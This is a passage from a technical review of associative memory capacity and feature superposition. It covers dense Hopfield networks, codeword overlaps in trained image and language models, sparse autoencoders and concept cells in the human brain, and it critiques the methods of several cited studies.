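Requiring each input to exceed the threshold by a margin allows for noise. The margin is measured in standard deviations of a unit's input across independent ±1 patterns. In Gardner's formula, the margin adds to every miss, so a margin of 1 lowers the limit for independent patterns from 2n to 0.52n.

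If the inputs come in large families with r = 0.8 and each needs its own random label, the standard deviation of the input within a family is only 0.6. The required margin is 1.67 relative to this standard deviation, and the limit falls further to 0.27n. Similar inputs therefore halve the number of labels that a unit can learn with this margin, although they do not reduce it when no margin is required, as Cover's count implies.

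Self-recall of a single family loses information instead. With the same margin, the network could store about 0.60n examples, slightly more than the 0.52n for independent patterns, but the total information would be 46% lower. Without a margin, it would be 8% lower. There is also a geometric limit that no learning rule can avoid. Two examples in this family typically differ at 18% of their units, so a cue with 9% of its units wrong can be equally close to both. For two independent patterns, this doesn't happen until about 25% of the units are wrong.

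### Dense associative memories

A dense associative memory, such as the exponential Hopfield network described earlier, compares its state with every stored pattern and uses a steeper function of the overlap than an ordinary Hopfield network does. With a polynomial energy of degree ℓ, pattern μ's contribution to a unit is its value there times q^(ℓ−1), where q is the pattern's overlap with the current state. Degree 2 gives the ordinary Hopfield network. The rectified version ignores negative overlaps.

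Raising the degree helps most with close neighbours. A sibling with q = 0.64 contributes 0.64 in an ordinary network but about 0.018 at degree 10. By the earlier calculation for families with r = 0.8, it then takes about 70 examples instead of three to reverse the distinguishing units.

Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, tested whether correlations between pixels matter beyond their effect on how far apart the patterns are. They used 784 units, one per pixel, and degrees from 6 to 38. From MNIST images converted to black and white, they assembled 53 sets of 50 patterns. The sets varied in mean Hamming distance, the average number of pixels at which two patterns differ. For comparison, they generated 50 sets of independent patterns with varying bias. They defined capacity as the largest number of patterns the memory could retrieve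 perfectly after one update from an undamaged cue.

For both kinds of data, capacity rose roughly exponentially with mean distance. At equal mean distance, capacity was slightly lower for MNIST, and the gap widened as the degree increased. Bielmeier and Friedland call the loss slight overall but significant at high degrees for images as close together as MNIST digits, which differ at about 112 pixels on average. They conclude that these memories handle interactions among features less well than they handle separate patterns.

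The experiment does not isolate that cause, because it matches the mean distance between patterns but does not control for the closest pairs. In an independent set with a mean distance of 112 pixels, the standard deviation of the distances is only about 10 pixels, so very close pairs are rare. Distances between real digits vary more, since two images of a 1 may be nearly identical. If two images differ at just 40 pixels, each contributes about eight times as much crosstalk to the other at degree 10 as a pattern at the mean distance would, and about 760 times as much at degree 30. A few close pairs could therefore explain why the gap grows with degree, even if interactions among features play no special role.

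The sets also contained only 50 patterns, and Bielmeier and Friedland excluded every result above 49. The comparison therefore covers only cases where the memory failed below about 0.06 patterns per unit, and it provides little evidence about the range where these networks have their main advantage.

A steep energy function can also fail when patterns are strongly correlated. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) studied networks that move from each stored pattern to the next, and all the polynomial versions recalled poorly at high correlation. The paper combined the two approaches by multiplying the overlaps by the inverse of Q before applying the steep function. When the network is in a stored pattern, the corrected overlap is one for that pattern and zero for the others. This rule recalls a sequence perfectly if its patterns are linearly independent, and it tolerated strong correlation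 better than the polynomial networks. However, it again requires a non-local calculation and is limited to n independent patterns.

### Similar photographs

In *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Zhao and Tang (2026) stored colour photographs in a memory with an exponential energy function. Their network applies a nonlinear transformation to the pixel values before comparing images. They gave it noisy cues, allowed one update, and counted an image as retrieved if the mean squared error was below 0.1. The network passed the test if it retrieved at least 90% of the images.

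The first 500 images in the TinyImageNet collection all showed goldfish, and the network reached its limit at 40 of them. Zhao and Tang then chose 500 well-separated images of similar brightness from 183 categories, at the same resolution, and the network retrieved all of them. They describe the new capacity as over 500, although the set contained exactly 500.

The criterion is too weak for these numbers to measure recall. The noisy cues for the selected set had a mean error of 0.063 before any update. After one update, the mean error was 0.027, but it was still only 0.045 when the correct image was missing from memory. A control with the CIFAR-10 image collection shows the problem more clearly. When Zhao and Tang normalised the comparisons, an ordinary network gave almost equal weight to all 500 stored images. It therefore returned nearly the same average image for every cue, yet still met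 the criterion for 91% of them.

A stricter measure does support the benefit of separation. The output was closer to the correct image than to any other stored image in 95% of cases for the selected set, compared with 8% for the goldfish. But the selection changed brightness as well as similarity, and bright images tend to score highly against any cue. Similarity within a category cannot be the whole explanation either, because 500 images of a different fish, the tench, also met the 90% criterion in another test at the same resolution.

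### Overlap among learned representations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separated the crosstalk caused by a memory's limited size from the crosstalk caused by similarity. Their memory is Hebbian, not dense. It stores M pairs, each consisting of a key and a value, in one matrix. Before storage, it converts every key into R random features, which approximate a chosen measure of similarity K between keys. When the cue is exactly key i and the values are random, the retrieved value has a cosine similarity to the correct one of about

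[1 + (M − 1)/R + Σ K_ij²]^(−1/2),

where the sum runs over all other keys j. Adding features reduces the second term but does not change the third, so overlap among the keys sets a ceiling on accuracy.

They measured this ceiling for 4,096 photographs, using the activations of ResNet50, a trained image-recognition network, as keys. The activations had 2,048 dimensions but varied mostly along a few of them. An effective dimension calculated from that variation was only about 6.5.

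| Keys | Sum of squared similarities | Ceiling on cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.658 | 0.652 |
| Each unit's mean subtracted | 0.050 | 0.979 |
| Correlations between units also removed | 0.008 | 0.996 |

Subtracting each unit's mean, which resembles the popularity correction for binary patterns, removed 97% of the overlap. This suggests that the largest departure from randomness in these activations was a shared average rather than finer structure. Whitening, which removes the correlations as well as the mean, raised the ceiling even though it also reduced the keys to 256 dimensions. Across 72 conditions on ResNet50 and one other network, the formula's predictions had a mean error of 0.004 with the overlap term and 0.29 without it.

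The ceiling also depends on how sharply K falls with distance. Zhang and colleagues kept this sharpness fixed for the three rows in the table. In a separate test, they set it for each kind of key according to the typical distance between those keys, then varied it. At 40% above that setting, the original ResNet50 activations reached a ceiling of about 0.997 without correction. At 30% below it, even whitened activations had a ceiling of only about 0.20. A sharper K separates similar keys much as a steeper energy function does, but it probably makes a memory less tolerant of cues that differ from the stored key. The theory cannot predict this loss of tolerance because it covers only exact cues.

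## How trained networks arrange correlated features

Zhang and colleagues used ResNet50 activations as keys, each describing a whole photograph with many features. Capacity limits for features concern the direction a network uses for a single feature, such as "contains a dog" or "is in French". If training leaves these directions close to random, the classical predictions about unit reuse could carry over to trained networks. But training could also arrange them to match the correlations in the data, in which case the random-pattern formulas would need correcting.

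### From patterns to codewords

Much research on this question assumes that networks represent features linearly. Each feature i has a codeword w_i, a list of n weights, one for each unit. For a given input, the network's activations are the sum of the codewords of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength v_i.

A layer of n units can hold at most n mutually perpendicular codewords. If the network represents M > n features, some codewords must overlap, which is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that this is common. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 units, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) from 4,096.

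To read out feature j, the network projects its activations onto w_j. If all codewords have length one, the result is

v_j + Σ v_i (w_i · w_j),

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The product w_i · w_j is the overlap of the two codewords, which here lies between −1 and 1. The terms for associative memories then translate as follows.

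| Associative memory | Trained network |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Codeword |
| Number of patterns, M | Number of features, M |
| Crosstalk | Interference |
| Unit usage, u_i | Number of features that unit i helps to represent |

Results about pattern memories carry over imperfectly to trained networks. When a memory recalls a pattern, all the other stored patterns contribute crosstalk. A trained network represents several features at once, and interference comes only from the features present in the current input.

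Codewords also have graded, signed weights. A unit may have a tiny weight in thousands of codewords, so its usage depends on how large a weight must be to count. Overlaps can be negative, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

A memory has to store whatever patterns it receives, whereas training sets the codewords and can move two that interfere. Training gives more weight to frequent features, because the loss is an average over inputs and errors on those features add more to it. The usual capacity criteria, by contrast, count errors in all patterns equally.

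Because several features can be active together, "correlation" can mean either co-activation, which is a property of the data, or codeword overlap, which is a property of the weights. For example, "January" and "February" often occur in the same article, but their codewords could point in similar, perpendicular or opposite directions.

### Interference under random codewords

Suppose the codewords are random unit vectors in n dimensions. The overlap of two codewords then has mean zero and variance 1/n, because the squares of a codeword's n components add up to one and the other codeword is equally likely to point in any direction.

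Now let s be the number of active features, each with strength one. An inactive feature j receives the sum of s overlaps with w_j. Since the codewords are independent, the variances of these overlaps add up, and the interference has a variance of

s/n.

With n = 1,000 and s = 20, the standard deviation is √0.02 ≈ 0.14, compared with a signal of 1. The standard deviation does not depend on which 20 features are active or how strongly they are correlated.

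Unlike crosstalk in a Hebbian memory, the variance does not depend on M. The number of features still matters because each one is another chance for an error. If the network counts a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, an inactive feature has a probability of about 0.0002 of being counted. With 10,000 features, that gives an average of about two false detections per input.

If features tend to occur together, s varies between inputs, which affects this estimate. Suppose half the inputs have 10 active features and half have 30. The average variance is unchanged, but false detections rise from two per input to about ten, nearly all of them in the inputs with 30.

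Correlation between features makes errors recur. A trained network's codewords are fixed, so if the same 20 features always appear together, they produce the same false detections every time. If features combined freely, there would be as many errors on average, but they would be scattered over many inputs. Gradient descent can remove a recurring error by moving a few codewords, whereas scattered errors pull the codewords in many directions. Training should therefore have more opportunity to improve on a random code when the data are correlated.

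### Geometric arrangements in small models

The standard model for studying such improvements comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. The model is a network trained to compress M artificial features into n dimensions and then reconstruct them. A ReLU function replaces negative outputs with zero.

With sparse, independent features, the codewords often formed regular shapes. The simplest is a pair of opposite codewords in one dimension. When one feature of the pair is active, the other receives an input of −1, which the ReLU removes. The pair causes errors only when both features are active, because their contributions cancel.

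Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, analyse these shapes with a measure from the 2022 work, the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i. A feature with a perpendicular codeword scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a member of an equilateral triangle in a plane scores 2/3. The scores of all features cannot add up to more than n. For 10,000 random codewords in 1,000 dimensions, each feature scores about 0.09 and the total is about 909. By this measure, random codewords already come within a tenth of the best possible arrangement, so a network with many sparse, independent features has little to gain from a regular one.

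Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for codewords to share dimensions. Incidental interference saves space, since a network can reuse dimensions for features that rarely appear together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". Structural interference reflects a relationship between features, such as the order of the days of the week.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. They find such groups in a larger network by adding up the n × n matrices w_i w_iᵀ, where w_i is the codeword for feature i, and examining the eigenvalues of the sum. In the example, the plane has an eigenvalue of 3/2 and the axis an eigenvalue of 2. Features can interfere only if their codewords have components in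 the same eigenspace, the set of directions with a common eigenvalue. The result does not depend on the order of the features.

However, we cannot tell from the eigenvalues why features share a space, because the 2022 models also formed triangles from unrelated features. To distinguish structural from incidental interference, we have to compare the codewords with the relationships between features in the data.

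### Helpful interference between words

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after discarding common words such as prepositions. They then recorded which of these words occurred in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, which gave about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples. Each word is a feature, so the experimenters know the true features and how often any two occur together.

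Their network has the same design as the 2022 model. Its reconstruction of feature i is

ReLU(‖w_i‖² v_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) v_j + b_i),

where v_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, the sum runs over the other words, and b_i is an adjustable bias. Unlike in the earlier formula, codewords can have any length, so the signal is ‖w_i‖² v_i.

In the 2022 account, the summed contributions from other features were noise that the network had to keep small or filter out. Prieto and colleagues show that this sum can help when features are correlated. Suppose two words always occur together, and each has a weight of 0.71 in a single shared dimension. The squared length of each codeword and the overlap between the two are then both about 1/2. When both words appear, each reconstruction receives 1/2 from the word itself and 1/2 from its partner, for the correct total of 1. If only one word appeared,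 both reconstructions would be 1/2, so this code works only while the correlation holds.

The same argument applies to many features. Without the ReLU, the best network projects the data onto the n directions in which they vary most, the principal components. If the data vary in no other direction, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference at feature i equals

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) v_i

once each feature's mean has been subtracted. The interference is then proportional to the correct answer. The squared lengths of the codewords in such a projection add up to n, so with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions the average is 0.1. Other words would supply 90% of an average word's reconstruction.

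This code also needs smaller weights. If a network uses the ReLU to filter out interference, every codeword needs a length of about one, and the squared weights add up to about M. For the projection they add up to n, a tenth as much in this example. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks weights, therefore favours codes that use correlations. The comparison is fair only if the data vary in just n directions. Word counts only come close to this, and the projection loses whatever lies outside those directions.

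### The effect of compression

Whether a network uses the correlations depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features arranged in a cycle, in which neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the codewords in a circle, as the projection would, so neighbours overlapped positively. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, which overlap negatively, and used the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, it made all the codewords perpendicular, so none overlapped.

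The word data showed a similar trend. With 200 dimensions, words from the same category, such as sports or personal names, formed clear clusters in two-dimensional maps of the codewords. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The maps came from UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts distances, so they do not show how large the overlaps were.

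In the articles, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the first two principal components of the month data form a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the codewords for the months formed the same circle, and no two were perpendicular. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The codeword for Christmas pointed towards the codewords for the months in which the word tends to appear, so the presence of December helped to reconstruct Christmas. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to that reconstruction almost cancelled out.

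As the number of dimensions grew further, the month codewords became nearly perpendicular before the Roman numeral codewords did. Month names occur more often than Roman numerals, so this order would be expected if training gives dimensions first to the features whose errors add most to the loss.

The reconstruction of less frequent words depended heavily on context. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in ordinary samples "Beatles" and the band members' surnames reached an R² above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When these context words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" at zero. The same bias makes the network underestimate a word in an unusual context.

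Helpful interference and filtering thus work together, and most of the words that could be read out needed the filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 with a linear readout, and another 4,073 reached it only with a nonlinear one. The remaining words, more than half the vocabulary, presumably did not reach it. Passing the linear test does not by itself show that interference helped, because a word whose codeword is nearly perpendicular to the others would pass without their help.

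Clustering does not show that a network represents features accurately, since words with an R² below 0.3 still lay near related words. The network encoded their general topic, such as science or medicine, but did not reliably encode which word was present. An overloaded memory can fail in much the same way, recovering the category but losing the specific example.

The strength of these effects depends partly on how Prieto and colleagues built the data. Pooling more lines into each sample strengthened the correlations and made more of the reconstruction linear. The results also held on a second text collection, and clusters and circles appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. But that transformer's task was to list the words it had seen so far, which is still close to reconstructing a set of words. The main experiments also used the same weights for encoding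 and decoding. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when helpful interference outweighs filtering.

### Structure without co-activation

Codewords can form a circle or a map even when their features occur together no more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions one city lay in from another, using the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so co-activation contained no information about geography.

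The network nevertheless learned a map of the cities. A linear readout trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, similarly developed circles because it computed with sines and cosines.

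Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features because the position along a direction represents a quantity. Presence-coding features, such as the words in the earlier experiment, indicate only whether something is there. A circle of months in a language model could therefore result from months occurring together in text, from calculations about dates, or from both. The overlaps alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but data on which features activate together can help.

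The city map needs two coordinates, however many cities it contains, so counting each city as a separate feature and comparing the total with n would greatly exaggerate how crowded the network is.

### Keeping co-active features apart

Co-activation can also push codewords apart. Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks, with fewer dimensions than classes, to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. In one condition, evidence for each class appeared independently. In another, classes came in pairs that were active together. In a third, the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together.

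Each condition has ten networks, trained from different random starting points, or seeds. The table shows how strongly the overlaps between classes correlate between two networks, on average. A value of 1 means that the overlaps follow the same pattern in both.

| Co-activation in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
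| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Around a cycle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When the classes were independent, the arrangement of their codewords was largely arbitrary. Pairing the classes made the two codewords in each pair perpendicular but left the rest of the arrangement free. The cycle almost completely determined the arrangement.

Unlike the perpendicular pairs, the codewords for "Beatles" and the words around it overlapped, so that each helped to reconstruct the others. The difference probably comes from the task. If there is evidence for two classes and their codewords overlap, each raises the other's score, which makes it harder to tell which has more evidence. In reconstruction, overlap helps because a related word is evidence that the target word is present. The form of the correlation matters too. Prieto and colleagues note that when the 2022 study correlated features in pairs,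 the data still varied substantially in every direction. A projection would then have made the members of a pair indistinguishable. Knowing that two features are active together is therefore not enough to predict even the sign of their overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues studied overlaps because attackers can exploit them. A small, deliberate change to an input can activate a combination of features that never occurs in natural data, and the combined interference can change the predicted class. Such changes carried over from one network to another in 5% of cases with independent classes and in 98% with the cycle. An estimate such as s/n averages over random codewords, so it does not limit the interference from an input designed to make it add up.

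### Random-looking overlaps that are not random

Stevinson and colleagues also measured codewords in image classifiers, which they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, after inserting a narrow layer before the output. The table compares the average absolute overlap with the value calculated for random directions. The last column shows how closely the overlaps agreed across networks trained from different seeds.

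| Dimensions | Measured size of overlap | Random directions | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The code is not random, because separately trained networks gave nearly the same pairs of classes the largest and smallest overlaps. Independent random codes would have a correlation of about zero in the last column. The size of the overlaps alone would not show this, since with 20 dimensions they are only slightly smaller than random ones.

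Stevinson and colleagues attribute the agreement to visual resemblance. The codeword for "cat", for example, lies closer to the one for "dog". Co-activation of the labels cannot explain the agreement, because each photograph has only one label.

Their experiments also show that the number of units can be a poor guide to the n in s/n. They trained classifiers with 384 units and no narrow layer on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories. With weak weight decay, 29 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and with strong weight decay only six did. If codewords spread randomly over six dimensions instead of 384, the standard deviation of the interference would be eight times larger.

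### How frequency changes the arrangement

Unequal frequencies can also make codewords less random, even if the features are independent. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of the 2022 model in which some features were much more common than others. They added a term that pulled each codeword towards length one so that the networks would represent every feature.

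Frequent features generally had codewords longer than one. In most of the networks, these codewords were more evenly spaced than random directions, since their overlaps varied less in size. Their mean squared overlap was close to the smallest possible value. Rare features had shorter codewords that overlapped more than random ones, and in some networks they almost coincided. When a few features were far more common than the rest, spacing became less even among the frequent features too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the most common features then take up more of the space.

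In one study, ordinary weight decay made networks drop rare features altogether, whereas it strengthened the semantic clusters in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a feature with a short codeword produces only a weak signal by itself, and only correlated features can compensate for this.

### Overlaps in language models

It is reasonable to expect near-random geometry in large networks, because random codewords are almost as good as any others when features are numerous, sparse and independent. Stevinson and colleagues also found largely arbitrary arrangements when the data imposed no structure. Liu and colleagues found evidence in language models by treating each token as a feature and taking its codeword from the language-model head, the final matrix that converts activations into a score for each token. Across four families of models, with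 roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/n, as it is for random codewords. However, the data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

Their theory predicts that the part of a model's prediction error due to interference should also fall as 1/n. After allowing for a constant error for each model family and dataset, they estimated an exponent of 0.91, compared with the predicted 1. This is a fairly good fit but only indirect evidence about the codewords, because wider models are usually also deeper.

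The mean squared overlap is itself a weak test of randomness. For M codewords of length one, it cannot be smaller than

(M − n)/(n(M − 1)).

With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 1.5% below the random value of 1/n. A result near 1/n therefore shows that the codewords spread evenly over all dimensions, but they could still have a detailed structure, as those of the CIFAR-100 classifiers do. A result far above 1/n rules out uniformly random directions.

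In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) measured overlaps between the input embeddings of several older language models. An input embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token before processing any context. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Luisto's means and standard deviations.

| Model | Dimensions | Mean overlap | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if random | Mean squared overlap relative to 1/n |
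|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 2.7 |
| T5 small | 512 | 0.06 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 58 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.31 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 100 |
| BERT base (uncased) | 768 | 0.44 | 0.098 | 0.036 | 158 |

None of these models matches the random baseline. GPT-2 and BERT differ from it most in their positive mean overlap, which implies that most embeddings share a common component, as the ResNet50 activations did. In GPT-2, the spread around the mean is only about one and a half times the random value. Luisto found that, after shifting and rescaling, the overlaps in all the models had nearly bell-shaped distributions.

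The GPT-2 figures also cast doubt on the 1/n rule for that family. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its language-model head, so Luisto should have measured the same vectors as Liu and colleagues. From the small model to the medium one, the number of dimensions rises by a third, but the mean squared overlap increases from 0.076 to 0.098 instead of falling. The rule may describe the trend across the four families without holding within each of them.

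If codewords inside a network also had a common component, giving a mean overlap of 0.27, the average interference with 20 active features would be 5.4 times the signal. A bias could cancel this average if it were constant, but if the number of active features varied between 10 and 30, it would vary between 2.7 and 8.1 times the signal. The network would then need a readout that ignored the common component.

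Tokens are also an imperfect substitute for features. Luisto notes that most embeddings are probably combinations of more basic directions. Two embeddings may overlap because their tokens share a feature, even if the codewords for the underlying features are perpendicular.

Researchers usually look for the underlying features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a small number of learned directions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained these repeatedly on ten language models, changing only the random seed. They counted a direction as recurring if another run contained one with an overlap of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 directions that mattered most to the model's predictions did not recur.

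The main cause was a few extremely large activation values, which made a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Each autoencoder rebuilt that direction from a different set of partly overlapping pieces. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, the recurrence rate among the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but the rate across all learned directions stayed between 44% and 68%. Overlaps between directions found by autoencoders may therefore reflect the training run as well as the language model. Token and class codewords avoid this problem because researchers can read them directly from the weights, but they cover only a small part of what a network represents.

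## Measured unit reuse in brains and trained networks

Two networks can have identical codeword overlaps but differ greatly in how many features each unit helps to represent, so testing the predictions about reuse requires counting the features per unit. Researchers have done this for neurons in the human brain, for image codes stored in a Willshaw network and, less directly, for language models.

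### How to test a code for randomness

The test starts with a table that has one row per feature and one column per unit. An entry is 1 if the unit helps represent the feature and 0 otherwise. The sum of a column is the unit's usage, and two features overlap wherever both their rows have a 1.

Real measurements are graded, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold for "takes part". This could be a firing rate clearly above baseline for a neuron, or a minimum absolute weight in the codeword for a trained network. The choice can change the measured usage greatly, so a finding should hold over a range of thresholds. In a random codeword over 1,000 units, for example, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.032. About 4.6% of them are more than two standard deviations from zero, and only 0.27% are more than three. With 10,000 features, the mean usage is therefore about 455 at the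 lower threshold and 27 at the higher one.

The spread of usage and the distribution of overlaps also need a baseline. The independent null model gives each feature k units at random, which produces the narrow binomial spread of usage described earlier. The usage-preserving null model keeps the number of units per feature and the usage of every unit, but shuffles which features use which units. Each step of the shuffle picks a feature that uses unit i but not unit j and another that uses j but not i, then swaps the two units between them. Repeating this many times can change how overlap is distributed among pairs of features, but not the mean overlap, which depends only on the usages.

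The following table has four features and 20 units, with k = 4.

| Feature | Unit 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Usage | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

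Cat and dog share three units, as do car and truck, and the other four pairs share only unit 1. The six overlaps add up to 10, compared with an average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.8 under the independent null model. Most of the excess comes from unit 1. The chance that any unit would serve all four features under that model is about 3%.

Under the usage-preserving null model, unit 1 stays in every row and the overlaps always add up to 10. The other units in use can be arranged in 10,656 ways, and in 432 of these, or 4%, the features form two separate pairs that each share three units. Uneven usage therefore does not easily explain the grouping into animals and vehicles. Four features are too few for a firm conclusion, but the same comparison works for thousands of features if a random sample of shuffled tables replaces the complete count.

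### When the choice of axes matters

Usage is meaningful only if individual units are meaningful. Suppose two features have the codewords (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit has a usage of one. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the codewords to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now takes part in both features and has a usage of two, but the codewords still have zero overlap and a linear readout works as well as before.

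*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this argument to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The choice of axes alone can produce such mixed responses. In the image network ResNet50, one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately makes the axes less arbitrary. Rotating the activations before a ReLU would make it cut off different combinations of them, which would change what the network computes. In a language model, the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, has largely arbitrary axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights with little or no effect on the output. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) within the layers apply a nonlinearity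 to thousands of individual neurons, so counting features per neuron makes more sense there. However, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* cautions that nonlinearities concentrate meaning in single neurons only to some extent.

The clearest case for measuring unit reuse is top-k selection, which keeps the k most active units and sets the others to zero. Each unit is then either on or off for each input, and the experimenter chooses k instead of an arbitrary activation threshold.

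*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports using MLP neurons as the units to count. In a circuit for matching verbs to nouns, many neurons had recognisable grammatical roles, such as marking a noun as singular. One had positive activations for the English pronoun "it" and negative ones for various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron that can activate with either sign may therefore need two columns in the table, one for each.

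### Concept cells in the human brain

The units in biological recordings are physical cells, so researchers don't have to choose which axes to treat as units. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, respond to a specific person or place in many different pictures and are called concept cells. *When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) compared recordings of these cells with models of memory.

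According to earlier estimates, about 0.23% of the neurons in this region represent any one concept, so f ≈ 0.0023. If each concept recruited its neurons independently, two concepts would share 0.23% of their neurons on average. Arbitrary pairs actually share less than 1%, and associated pairs share 4–5%, around 20 times the chance value.

The figure for arbitrary pairs is compatible with more overlap than chance would produce, since their mean overlap could be more than four times the random value and still be below 1%. By the earlier formula linking overlap to usage, the standard deviation of usage could then be as large as 1.8 times the mean.

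#### How many concepts a neuron responds to

The data set covers 4,066 neurons from 100 recording sessions with epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. The patients looked at pictures of people and places they knew. A sizable fraction of the neurons responded to five or six concepts, and some responded to ten or more.

Such numbers would be very unlikely if concepts were assigned to neurons independently. Suppose a session included 100 concepts, chosen without regard to the neurons' responses. A neuron would respond to 0.23 of them on average. Among neurons that responded to at least one, about two in 100,000 would respond to five or more.

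But the pictures included groups of associated concepts, which share more neurons than they would by chance. Gastaldi and colleagues therefore tested three ways of building such groups. In all three, each memory uses 200 of the network's 100,000 neurons, and two memories in the same group share eight neurons, compared with 0.4 by chance.

- The hierarchical generative model first selects a parent set of 5,000 neurons for each group. Every memory in the group includes each parent neuron with a probability of 4% and no other neurons.
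- The indicator neuron model also starts from a parent set, but a smaller one whose neurons have a high probability of joining each memory. Other neurons can join with a low probability.
- The iterative model has no parent set. It builds memories one at a time, takes enough neurons from each earlier memory to reach the required overlap, and fills the remaining places with neurons that the group has not used yet.

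All three models have the same memory size and target overlap, so the total usage within a group and the sum of u_i(u_i − 1) are the same. The mean and variance of usage across the network are therefore also the same. The models can differ only in finer details of the distribution, such as how many neurons have very high usage. In a group of 16 memories, the hierarchical generative model predicts that only about six in 10,000 responding neurons belong to five or more memories. The iterative model probably predicts more because a neuron that already belongs to several memories has several chances to join the next one.

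Gastaldi and colleagues simulated each recording session to compare the models with the data. They grouped the pictures by how strongly the concepts were associated on the web, built memory groups of the same sizes, and sampled as many responding neurons as the real session had found. In 40 simulations of each model, only the iterative model matched the number of neurons that responded to many concepts. They concluded that this part of the brain does not organise groups of memories hierarchically.

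The result counts against two specific hierarchical models, but a different hierarchy might still fit. Some neurons may also be more excitable than others and so easier to recruit, which Gastaldi and colleagues mention as an alternative model. They left out neurons that responded to nothing, because silent neurons often escape detection. The comparison therefore covers only the shape of the distribution among responding neurons and can't be used to estimate mean usage across the region.

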